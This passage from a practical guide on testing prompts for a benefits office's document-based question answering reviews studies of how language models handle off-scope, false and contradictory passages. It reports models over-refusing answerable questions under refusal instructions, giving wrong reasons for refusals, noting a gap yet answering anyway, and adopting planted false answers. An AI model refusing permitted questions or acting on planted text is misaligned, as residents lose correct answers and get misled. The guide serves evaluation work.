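For the same 200 questions, the researchers asked the models in a separate request whether each passage concerned the entity, time and place in the question. The models accepted every correct passage but rejected only 62.4 percent of the off-scope ones, even though each explicitly stated its date, place or entity. Gemma 3 12B rejected 194 of the 200 off-scope passages, while Llama 3.1 8B rejected only 65.

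On questions where a model had correctly rejected the off-scope passage, it still chose the planted answer 20.3 percent of the time when that passage was the only one in the prompt. OLMo 2 again raises the average, but even Gemma did this on 13 of 99 questions. This resembles the problem of reasoning models that notice a gap and answer anyway, but here each model judged the passage and answered the question in separate requests, so it may not have noticed the mismatch while answering.

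This favours running the check as a separate step and having software act on the result. If software had used Gemma's verdicts to remove passages before asking the question, it would have removed 97 percent of the off-scope passages and none of the correct ones. Real pages are longer and often don't state their scope, so the results would be worse. The check also doesn't catch false passages, because a passage can make a false statement about Nebraska in 1997 and still be in scope.

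### Telling the model to use only passages that apply

Wang and colleagues then instructed the models to use only evidence that "applies to the exact entity, time, population, and conditions asked about" and not to correct that evidence with outside knowledge. If the applicable evidence was insufficient, or contradictory in a way the passages couldn't resolve, the models had to choose "Insufficient information". The table shows each result without and with this instruction. The first row covers all 959 questions.

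| Passages supplied | Correct | Planted wrong answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alone | 98.7%, 91.3% | 0.6%, 3.1% | 0.2%, 0.8% |
| Off-scope alone | 56.8%, 7.0% | 29.3%, 15.1% | 12.2%, 77.9% |
| False alone | 17.9%, 13.9% | 75.4%, 69.4% | 6.4%, 13.2% |
| Correct and off-scope | 98.8%, 93.8% | 0.9%, 1.9% | 0.0%, 2.0% |
| Correct and false | 77.1%, 42.3% | 21.0%, 12.6% | 1.7%, 44.5% |

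When the models received only the off-scope passage, the instruction halved the planted answers, mainly by making the models abstain. Correct answers almost disappeared, but the models had been giving those from memory, which a benefits office doesn't want. Without OLMo 2, planted answers fell from 20.6 to 5.5 percent, so the instruction worked better for most of these models than the average suggests.

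The result for contradictory passages is less encouraging. Abstentions rose to 44.5 percent, but the models answered only about 76 percent of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 78 percent before. On these averages, abstaining removed about the same share of right answers as wrong ones. The same wording led Gemma to abstain on 99.4 percent of these questions and Qwen3 32B on 7.2 percent.

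In the first row, where the prompt contained only the correct passage, accuracy fell by 7.4 points but abstentions rose by less than one point. Most of the lost answers therefore became wrong answers, even though the only passage gave the right one. The two smaller Qwen3 models account for most of the loss, with 77.9 and 81.3 percent correct under the instruction. The long instruction may have been hard for them to follow, or having to reply with a single letter may have done more harm when the prompt also required several checks. The paper doesn't explain the loss, and its results can't show which clause was responsible because the instruction changed several things at once.

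### Why a faithful model repeats a false passage

In the third row, a model that follows the instruction has to give the wrong answer, $5.15. The false passage is the only evidence, it concerns the right state and date, and it answers the question. The instruction does not allow the model to correct the passage from outside knowledge. Wang and colleagues still count $5.15 as an error, because they score every answer by whether it is true.

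Gemma shows the conflict most clearly. It followed the instruction almost perfectly, abstaining on 92.5 percent of questions when given only the off-scope passage and on nearly all questions when given contradictory passages. Given the correct passage, it answered 99.0 percent of questions correctly. But it also repeated the false passage on 93.5 percent of questions, up from 77.9 percent without the instruction.

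An earlier test, *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024), counted an answer as correct if it followed a false passage, whereas Wang and colleagues' test would have counted rejecting the false claim as a success. *FaithEval* used about 1,000 school science questions, each with a passage written to support a false answer, such as that wood is magnetic. The prompt told the models to use only the information in the context. GPT-4o answered 96.3 percent of the questions correctly without a passage. With the false passages, it gave the answer the passage supported 47.5 percent of the time.

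Both scoring rules are valid, but a team has to choose one before it can tell whether a prompt has improved. Rewarding answers that follow the page is the better choice for the benefits office, because the office's rules change and it can correct its own pages.

Some newer models override documents without being asked. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet faithfully reported 66.7 percent of official-sounding documents that contradicted an established claim. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the share fell to 10.3 percent, often because the model treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. With reasoning, it also faithfully reported only 42.4 percent of the documents that agreed with the established claim, apparently because some of those claims sounded unlikely. A new benefit rule can sound unlikely too, so an office that asks for reasoning should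 test the model on a few surprising but correct rules.

### When the documents contradict each other

Ming and colleagues also tested 18 models, all released by September 2024, on about 2,400 questions whose context lacked the answer and about 1,500 for which two documents gave different answers, such as two names for the tiger in *Life of Pi*. The prompts told the models to answer "unknown" when the answer was missing and "conflict" when the documents disagreed. On contradictory documents, the GPT-4 models averaged 89.35 percent accuracy and Microsoft's small Phi-3 models averaged 5.8 percent.

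On the original, consistent contexts, the conflict instruction lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90 to 85 percent and GPT-4o's from 85 to 83 percent. The instruction is therefore a poor choice for a collection in which pages hardly ever disagree.

Asking for reasoning improved the scores on both kinds of flawed context, though the best model still reached only 71.8 percent when the answer was missing. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, which counted a response as correct if it mentioned the expected word anywhere. The prompt asked for a short answer followed by an explanation, and a long explanation has more chances to include a word like "conflict".

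RefusalBench covers a wider range of flaws. Muhamed and colleagues took questions that leading models could already answer and used language models to introduce one of six problems:

- the question or passage has several possible meanings;
- the passages contradict each other;
- a necessary fact is missing;
- the question assumes something that the passages contradict;
- the passages have the wrong level of detail, such as two salaries when the question asks for the average of fifty;
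- the question asks for an opinion or a prediction.

Each flaw came in three levels of severity, and the question was answerable only at the mildest. The prompt listed a refusal code for each flaw, with an explanation and an example. A refusal counted as accurate only if it had the right code. There were 1,600 cases with a single passage and 1,506 with ten.

Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy with a single passage, 73.0 percent, but dropped to 36.1 percent with ten. DeepSeek-R1 had the best result with ten passages, 47.4 percent, down from 62.3 percent with one. The table shows how differently the models balanced the two errors.

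| Model | Refused answerable questions, one passage | Answered when it should refuse, one passage | Refused with the right code, ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% | 39.9% |
| Three Claude models | 32% to 42% | about 11% | 36.1% to 45.9% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% | 26.2% |

When given one passage, models were best at recognising missing information, with 76 to 98 percent accuracy. The hardest problem to recognise was the wrong level of detail, which no model identified in more than 31.1 percent of cases. Models often gave "missing information" as the reason when the problem was something else. GPT-4o refused most of the flawed questions but gave the right reason in only 54.1 percent of its refusals.

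The reason recorded in the log can affect how someone fixes the documents. If two pages give different allowances but the recorded reason is "missing information", whoever maintains the documents may write a third page when they should delete one of the first two.

Letting Claude 4 Sonnet think for up to 4,096 tokens improved its refusal accuracy by less than one point. The models tested all date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. However, models wrote and checked the flaws used in the test, and flaws in real documents may be harder to notice.

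### A label on the passage can change the answer

Most RAG prompts put a label such as "Context:" or "Reference:" before the passages. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) tested whether the label matters. They took 500 difficult multiple-choice questions and put a statement before each one that presented a wrong option as correct, such as "The answer is (B)" with that option's text. They changed only the label in front of the statement. In a second version, they put the wrong answer in a short background passage. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer.

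| Label | Bare statement | Short passage |
|---|---|---|
| "Instruction:" | 95.6% | 39.2% |
| "Reference:" | 80.2% | 39.4% |
| No label | 72.4% | 29.8% |
| "Example:" | 11.4% | 23.2% |

GPT-5.5 answered 85.4 percent of these questions correctly when the prompt contained no such statement. Three other models also adopted bare statements more often under "Instruction:" than under "Example:", by 53 to 73 points. In the second column, which is closer to what a RAG system does, the gap between "Reference:" and "Example:" is about 16 points, still larger than the effect of many wording changes that teams deliberately test.

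Restriction wording made the problem worse. When the prompt ended by telling GPT-5.5 to choose the answer based on the reference, it adopted 99.6 percent of the wrong statements labelled "Reference:". It adopted almost none of the wrong solutions to arithmetic problems, presumably because it could work out the answer itself, which it can't do for a fact like a council's allowance.

Labelling every passage "Example:" would be a bad defence against false documents, because a label that makes a model ignore wrong statements will probably make it ignore correct ones too. The study used only wrong statements, so it did not test this, and Zhu and colleagues warn against treating labels as a defence. Their result is a practical reason to keep the label fixed when comparing two prompts, and to record which label was used.

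The phrasing of a false claim in a passage also affects whether a model accepts it. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, put false facts into 19 kinds of phrasing and gave them to 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The models accepted the false facts more often when they were phrased as commands, in formal wording, or with appeals to emotion or authority, and less often when they were hedged or reported as someone's belief. An outdated page on a council's website is formal and has the council's authority, so it is close to the most persuasive kind of wrong passage.

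### What to ask for in the prompt and what to check elsewhere

A prompt can ask the model to compare what it has been given. It can require the model to match the town and period in the question, to name the date of a page, and to report a disagreement instead of choosing a side. The benefits office could add this to its template:

> Use a passage only if it is about our town and the period the resident asks about. Give the date of the page each figure comes from. If two pages disagree, give both figures with their dates and say that they disagree.

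A couple might then read, "Our page from January gives 330 euros for a household of two, but an undated page gives 310. Please call the office to confirm." This is more useful than the single word "conflict" in Ming and colleagues' test, because the couple learns both amounts and the office learns which pages to compare. None of these studies tested this wording. Since related instructions led to fewer correct answers on good documents, the office should check how often its pages disagree before adding the last sentence.

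The model can only name a date that is in the prompt. Passages often lose their date and title when software cuts a page into pieces, so the software should put the page's title, town and date of last change in front of each passage. If it has that information, it can also remove expired rules and pages from other towns before they reach the model, which is more dependable than telling the model to ignore them.

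When a model receives both a correct and a false passage, asking the question twice, with the passages in opposite orders, can reveal the conflict. In Wang and colleagues' test, models chose the planted answer on 38.1 percent of questions when the false passage came first and on 3.9 percent when it came second. Reversing the order would therefore have changed the answer in at least about nine in ten of the errors made with the false passage first. Software could flag questions whose two answers differ for a person to check. Asking twice doubles the cost of each question, so it makes most sense for amounts and deadlines.

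Reversing the order can't help when the false page is the only one. A page with the right town and year but the wrong amount would pass every check the prompt asks for, and the more closely the model follows the prompt, the more reliably it will repeat that amount. Finding the error takes a second source. The benefits office probably has one in the table of rates it uses to make payments, and ordinary software can compare every amount in an answer with that table before the resident sees the answer.

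## Testing a prompt on one's own documents, and again when the model changes

The benefits office's template now has instructions about parts of a question the documents don't cover, qualifiers, copied evidence, towns and dates. The evidence for each instruction comes from tests on other people's documents, mostly with older models, and nobody has tested the instructions together. Testing them on a few hundred of the office's own questions would show which ones help, though preparing those questions is most of the work.

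### Collecting the questions

Residents' real questions make the best test because they contain misspellings, multiple parts and mistaken assumptions, which staff tend to leave out when they invent questions. The office can draw a random sample from its chat logs or emails and remove the names. A random sample also shows what share of questions the office's pages don't answer. It may include few questions about appeals, so the office can add more, as long as it reports their results separately.

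Building the test from complaints about the current prompt makes any new prompt look better than it is. A model's answers vary from run to run, so some of the failures behind the complaints happened by chance and would disappear if the office ran the old prompt again.

Difficult questions are still useful for checking the testing software. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) compared three commercial RAG products, one made by their employer, in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*. They first tried their software on 107 questions that had caused trouble in pilot runs or had no answer in the documents. This exposed five faults, one of which would have scored every refusal as a wrong answer. They then froze the setup and ran the full 1,000 questions.

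Someone who revises a prompt five times against the same test questions will partly fit it to those questions, so about a third of the questions should stay unused until the wording is final.

### Four versions of the documents

Each question needs several sets of passages. For the couple who ask about the amount, the payment months and the appeal deadline, they could look like this:

| Version | Passages supplied | A good answer |
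|---|---|---|
| Full | The allowance page and a page about appeals, written for the test if necessary | Gives all three facts |
| Partial | The allowance page without the appeals page | Gives the amount and months and says that the deadline is missing |
| Missing | The closest pages that contain none of the three facts, such as one on housing benefit | Says that the pages don't cover the question |
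| Misleading | The neighbouring town's page, or last winter's | Doesn't present the old or foreign figures as the town's current ones |

The version without the answer should use the passages that the office's own search ranks highest among those that lack it, as in Setiawan's test. These are harder to recognise as useless than random pages, and they are what the model will receive when the search fails.

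Software can make the misleading versions by swapping names and numbers, but a person has to read the results. Setiawan read 200 altered passages and found that 26 made no sense. One put a Washington, D.C. hospital in South Yarra, a suburb in Australia. The software also worked cleanly on only 40 percent of the questions from Natural Questions and 66 percent of those from HotpotQA, and these were the easier questions. Given good passages, the models matched the reference answer on them more often than on the rest, by 22.6 percentage points for Natural Questions and 10.7 for HotpotQA.

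The full version needs checking too. Setiawan read 200 sets of passages that each contained the reference answer word for word and found that 8 didn't support it.

### Changing one instruction and running both prompts

With the questions and passages ready, the office can compare two prompts as follows:

1. Copy the current prompt and change one instruction. Keep the model version, its settings, the passages, their order and the label in front of them the same.
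2. Send both prompts with every question and every version of the documents, on the same day and in mixed order.
3. Repeat the whole run at least three times.
4. Count how many verdicts differ between the current prompt's own runs.
5. Have someone read every answer whose verdict changed from one prompt to the other, without knowing which prompt produced it.

Changing several things at once, as RAGBench's refusal prompt did, makes it unclear which change mattered. Once each instruction has passed its own test, the office should also test the whole template, because two sentences that are harmless separately may cause refusals when combined.

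The tester should also save each prompt exactly as the model received it. Do Rosario and colleagues discovered from their logs, after the test, that their instruction to decline had never reached their own company's product. The product didn't accept a system prompt with each request, and no error had appeared.

The fourth step is to measure how much the results vary when the same prompt is run again. In Do Rosario and colleagues' test, about 1 to 3 percent of outcomes changed between repeats with nothing else changed. If the current prompt's verdicts change on 3 percent of questions between repeats, a new prompt that changes 4 percent of the verdicts may have had very little effect.

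Reading the changed answers shows details that the counts leave out. Setiawan's refusal sentence, for example, suppressed a wrong answer about who played Yoda in *Revenge of the Sith* ("Tom Kane", when it was Frank Oz) and a right answer about a halftime performer ("Jordan Fisher"). The staff who answer the office's phones can quickly read 20 such cases from its own pages and say which losses matter. They should also read some of the unchanged answers, since both prompts may make the same mistake and the judge model may miss it both times.

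### How many questions it takes to tell 8 percent from 4

RAGBench's 100 questions were too few to tell GPT-4o's hallucination rate of 8 percent with the refusal prompt from its 4 percent with chain of thought. To say how many would be enough, testers usually accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where there is none and ask for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. If each prompt gets its own set of questions, the number needed per prompt is about

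7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 follows from the two chosen percentages. For 8 and 4 percent, this comes to 7.85 × (0.0736 + 0.0384) / 0.0016, or about 550 questions per prompt and 1,100 in all.

A paired comparison gives both prompts the same questions, which already halves the total. It usually saves more than that, because only the changed verdicts matter. If b is the share of questions that improve and c the share that get worse, the number needed is about

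7.85 × (b + c) / (b − c)²

Going from 8 to 4 percent means that b − c is 4 percentage points, but b + c can vary.

| Questions that improve | Questions that get worse | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | about 200 |
| 5% | 1% | about 290 |
| 6% | 2% | about 390 |
| 7.7% | 3.7% | about 560 |

The last row applies if the two prompts' errors are independent. More often, both prompts fail on the same difficult questions, so 300 is a reasonable number to plan for. When very few verdicts change, a simpler check is to count the changes in each direction. Six in one direction and none in the other would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time, and five and none about 6 percent.

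These numbers apply to each version of the documents separately. If one question in ten has no answer in the office's pages, 300 real questions will include only about 30 unanswerable ones. The missing version solves this problem by making every question unanswerable.

Repeating a question reduces noise, but the repeats don't count as extra questions. Do Rosario and colleagues asked 18 questions three times each, all with answers missing from the documents. Their own company's product answered in 9 of the 54 trials and OpenAI's in 12. That is equivalent to 3 and 4 questions out of 18, which is no evidence of a difference. They give a 95 percent interval of 9 to 29 percent for their product's rate, but this treats the 54 trials as independent. Calculated from 18 questions, the interval is about 6 to 39 percent.

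### Putting a price on the errors

In the test, a refusal instruction may prevent some wrong answers but also lose some right ones. Whether to keep it then depends on how bad a wrong answer is. The office can score a correct answer as 1, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −λ, where λ is the number of correct answers it would give up to prevent one wrong one. For a traffic-sign quiz, λ might be 1, and for appeal deadlines it might be 5 or more.

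In Setiawan's results with good passages, the refusal sentence turned 378 answers into refusals. Of those answers, 173 had been correct and 205 wrong. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −λ and a refusal 0, the sentence changes the total score for these questions from 173 − 205λ to 0. It therefore raises the score if λ is greater than 173/205, or about 0.84.

By that calculation, the sentence is worth using even if a wrong answer does slightly less harm than a right one does good. But exact matching overstates the errors. The 205 wrong answers include 134 near misses that shared a word with the reference; "Kovind", for example, would count as wrong where the reference was "Ram Nath Kovind". If all 134 were correct, the sentence removed 307 right answers and 71 wrong ones, and λ would have to exceed 4.3 for the sentence to be worth using. Some of the 134 probably shared a word by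 accident, so the true threshold lies somewhere between these two estimates. Narrowing that wide range would require someone to read the answers.

The 378 answers were all to questions that the documents did answer. When the documents lacked the answer, the sentence lowered the average answer rate from 6.2 to 0.3 percent, so it prevented about 5.8 unsupported answers per 100 questions. On answerable questions, it removed 5.8 correct answers per 100 (the match is a coincidence) and 6.8 wrong ones. If u is the share of questions without an answer in the documents, the gain per 100 questions is

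(1 − u) × (6.8λ − 5.8) + u × 5.8λ

The table gives the λ above which the gain is positive.

| Questions without an answer | Threshold, exact matches only | Threshold, near misses counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.84 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 1.2 |

An office that sets λ at 5 should use the sentence in every case here. An office that sets λ at 2 should use the sentence if half of the questions have no answer, but with the smaller shares it can't decide without knowing how many of the near misses were right. This calculation also includes the benefit of the instruction removing wrong answers from answerable questions, which the break-even formula applied to GPT-5-mini leaves out.

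The thresholds are averages over three small models, and Phi-4-mini accounts for most of both the gains and the losses. For Qwen2.5, which rarely answered without support, the unanswerable questions would barely change the threshold. The calculation is worth repeating with the office's own counts.

### Three products ranked with a penalty for wrong answers

Do Rosario and colleagues scored whole products in this way, with λ set at 4. With that penalty, a system should answer only if it is more than 80 percent sure, because p − 4(1 − p) is positive only when the probability p of being right is above 0.8. They gave products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai the same 1,000 documents, one for each of 1,000 short factual questions, and asked every question three times. Eighteen of the documents lacked the answer because of an accident in collection. The researchers kept them and counted any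 answer to those questions as wrong, even a true one, since the documents couldn't have supported it.

All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. They disclosed this, hid the products' names from the judge models and published their logs. The company's product came last of the three on the main score, so the ranking at least doesn't favor their employer.

| Product | Correct | Refused | Answered although the documents lacked the answer | Score with λ = 4 |
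|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Google | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 0.767 |

Google's product has the most correct answers because it answers almost every question. Of its 53 answers to questions that the documents didn't cover, 33 were true. The model had presumably learned these public facts in training, but it is unlikely to have learned a town's heating allowance.

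The penalty moves OpenAI's product into first place. The order of the other two, CustomGPT.ai and Google, depends on the size of the penalty, λ. At λ = 4, the gap between them is too small to be reliable. Based on the published scores, CustomGPT.ai overtakes Google at a λ of about 5.6, and at λ = 9 it leads by 0.645 to 0.588.

The share of unanswerable questions, only 1.8 percent in this test, matters even more than the penalty for a wrong answer. At 10 percent, the same results would give OpenAI a score of about 0.72, CustomGPT.ai 0.65 and Google 0.40. Google would fall to third place once the share passed roughly 3 percent. This projection rests on 18 questions, so the exact figures mean little. Still, a test in which nearly every question has an answer would badly mislead a buyer whose documents have many gaps.

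### The same instruction on another model

OpenAI's and Google's products received the same instruction to rely on the documents and to decline using specified wording if the answer was missing. OpenAI's product, running GPT-5.4, answered in 12 of the 54 trials where it should have declined, while Google's, running Gemini 3 Flash, answered in 53. The products also search differently, so the models may not explain the whole gap. But Ebrahimzadeh and Salili saw similar differences when they put the same text directly into the prompt. A warning made GPT-5-mini refuse far more often but hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash.

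One likely reason is that models differ in how readily they guess before anyone instructs them. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions and no documents. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined or only partly answered. "Hallucination" here means factually false. The figures for OpenAI's models come from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

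| Model, autumn 2026 | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

OpenAI's models ran at their maximum reasoning effort and Google's at "high".

The rate excludes correct answers, so a rate of 59 percent doesn't mean that 59 percent of all answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate and net score of 54 (correct minus wrong answers, per 100 questions) together imply that it got about 59 percent of the questions right and 5 percent wrong. A model that answers more questions correctly can give fewer wrong answers in total and still have a higher rate.

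These rates show how much default behavior differs between models of the same generation, though they don't predict what a model will do with the office's pages in the prompt. A refusal instruction strong enough to restrain a model that guesses by default may well make a cautious one refuse too often. An office that switches between GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 should expect to revise that instruction first.

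Newer models from the same developer aren't reliably more cautious. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* gives a hallucination rate of 86 percent for GPT-5.5. The later GPT-5.6 Sol guessed more often, at 92 percent, and GPT-6 Astra less often, at 51 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a 38-point drop in the rate from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

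GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59 percent, compared with 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, may not mean the newer model is worse, because Artificial Analysis changed the test in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy. The benefits office would have the same problem if someone replaced half of its test questions between two models, because the old and new rates would no longer measure the same thing.

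### Answers from documents have improved more slowly

A drop in guessing without documents doesn't bring an equal improvement in answering from them. Surge AI's test GDP.pdf has models answer from 100 professional PDFs, with 4,592 pages that include tables, charts and footnotes. A model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion that experts set, so it can fail for an omission as well as an error. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in early September that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.2 percent of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra 33.2 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 26.2 percent. Five days later it reported 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31 percent for GPT-6 Astra. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the guessing rate fell by 41 points, while the share of tasks passed rose by only four or five.

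GDP.pdf also tests chart reading and reasoning across many pages, so it is a demanding test for an office with short policy pages. But it scores whether the whole answer is right, which is what a resident would care about.

An upgrade can make answers less complete even when the model's overall score improves. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, on Artificial Analysis's overall index. But it scored 14 points lower on SWE-Atlas-QnA, which tests answers to questions about software code, because it more often left out key facts.

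Published comparisons of prompt wording are of limited help because they lag behind model releases. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested four models from 2025. Zhu and colleagues tested passage labels on GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2.

### What to run when the model changes

The office should keep its questions, passages and judge unchanged and run three comparisons:

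- the old model and the new one, both with the current prompt;
- the new model with the current prompt and with each instruction removed in turn;
- the new model at each reasoning setting the office might use.

Removing instructions is the step people are most likely to skip. Prompts tend to grow because people add a sentence after each complaint and never take one out. A sentence that stopped the old model from inventing deadlines may only cause refusals in the new one. If the old model is no longer available, testers can use its stored answers instead of rerunning it, provided the same judge scores both models' answers.

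The computing cost is small. A test with two prompts, 300 questions, four versions of the documents and three repeats produces 7,200 answers. Do Rosario and colleagues paid less than $900 for about 16,000 calls to the systems they tested and 33,000 verdicts from judge models. The office will probably spend more on staff time for reading the changed answers.

A large change in the search or in the documents also calls for a new run.

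### Matching the symptom to the wording

Before rewording the prompt, the tester should check which passages the model received. In pilot runs of CustomGPT.ai's product, a third of the failures occurred even though the retrieved text contained the answer. A better prompt might fix those. If the model didn't receive the right passage, a prompt can at most get it to say that it can't answer. Checking for citations isn't enough, because 98 percent of the product's wrong answers in the main test cited sources.

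The suggested wordings below are starting points, and each needs the same test as any other change.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a deadline that no passage gives | The prompt doesn't provide for missing information | "If the passages don't contain the answer, say that our pages don't cover it." |
| Refuses although a passage has the answer | Too many warnings, or too much text around the passage | Remove all but one prohibition, allow "what follows directly from" the passages, and supply fewer of them |
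| Refuses a whole question when one part is missing | A fixed refusal sentence | "Answer each part. Say which part our pages don't cover." |
| Turns "most" into "all" or "may" into "will" | The model shortens the source or answers yes or no | "Keep conditions and words such as 'most', 'may' and 'usually'." |
| Leaves out the payment months | The prompt asks for brevity, or the new model writes less | "Include every amount, date and condition that applies." |
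| Notes a gap in its reasoning and answers anyway | The prompt asks for a check but attaches no consequence | "If you wrote 'none' for a part, don't answer that part." |
| Uses the neighbouring town's figures | Passages don't show which town or year they concern | Add town and date to each passage, then "Use a passage only if it is about our town and the period asked about." |
| Repeats an outdated amount from the office's own page | The page is wrong | Correct the page, since no wording will help |
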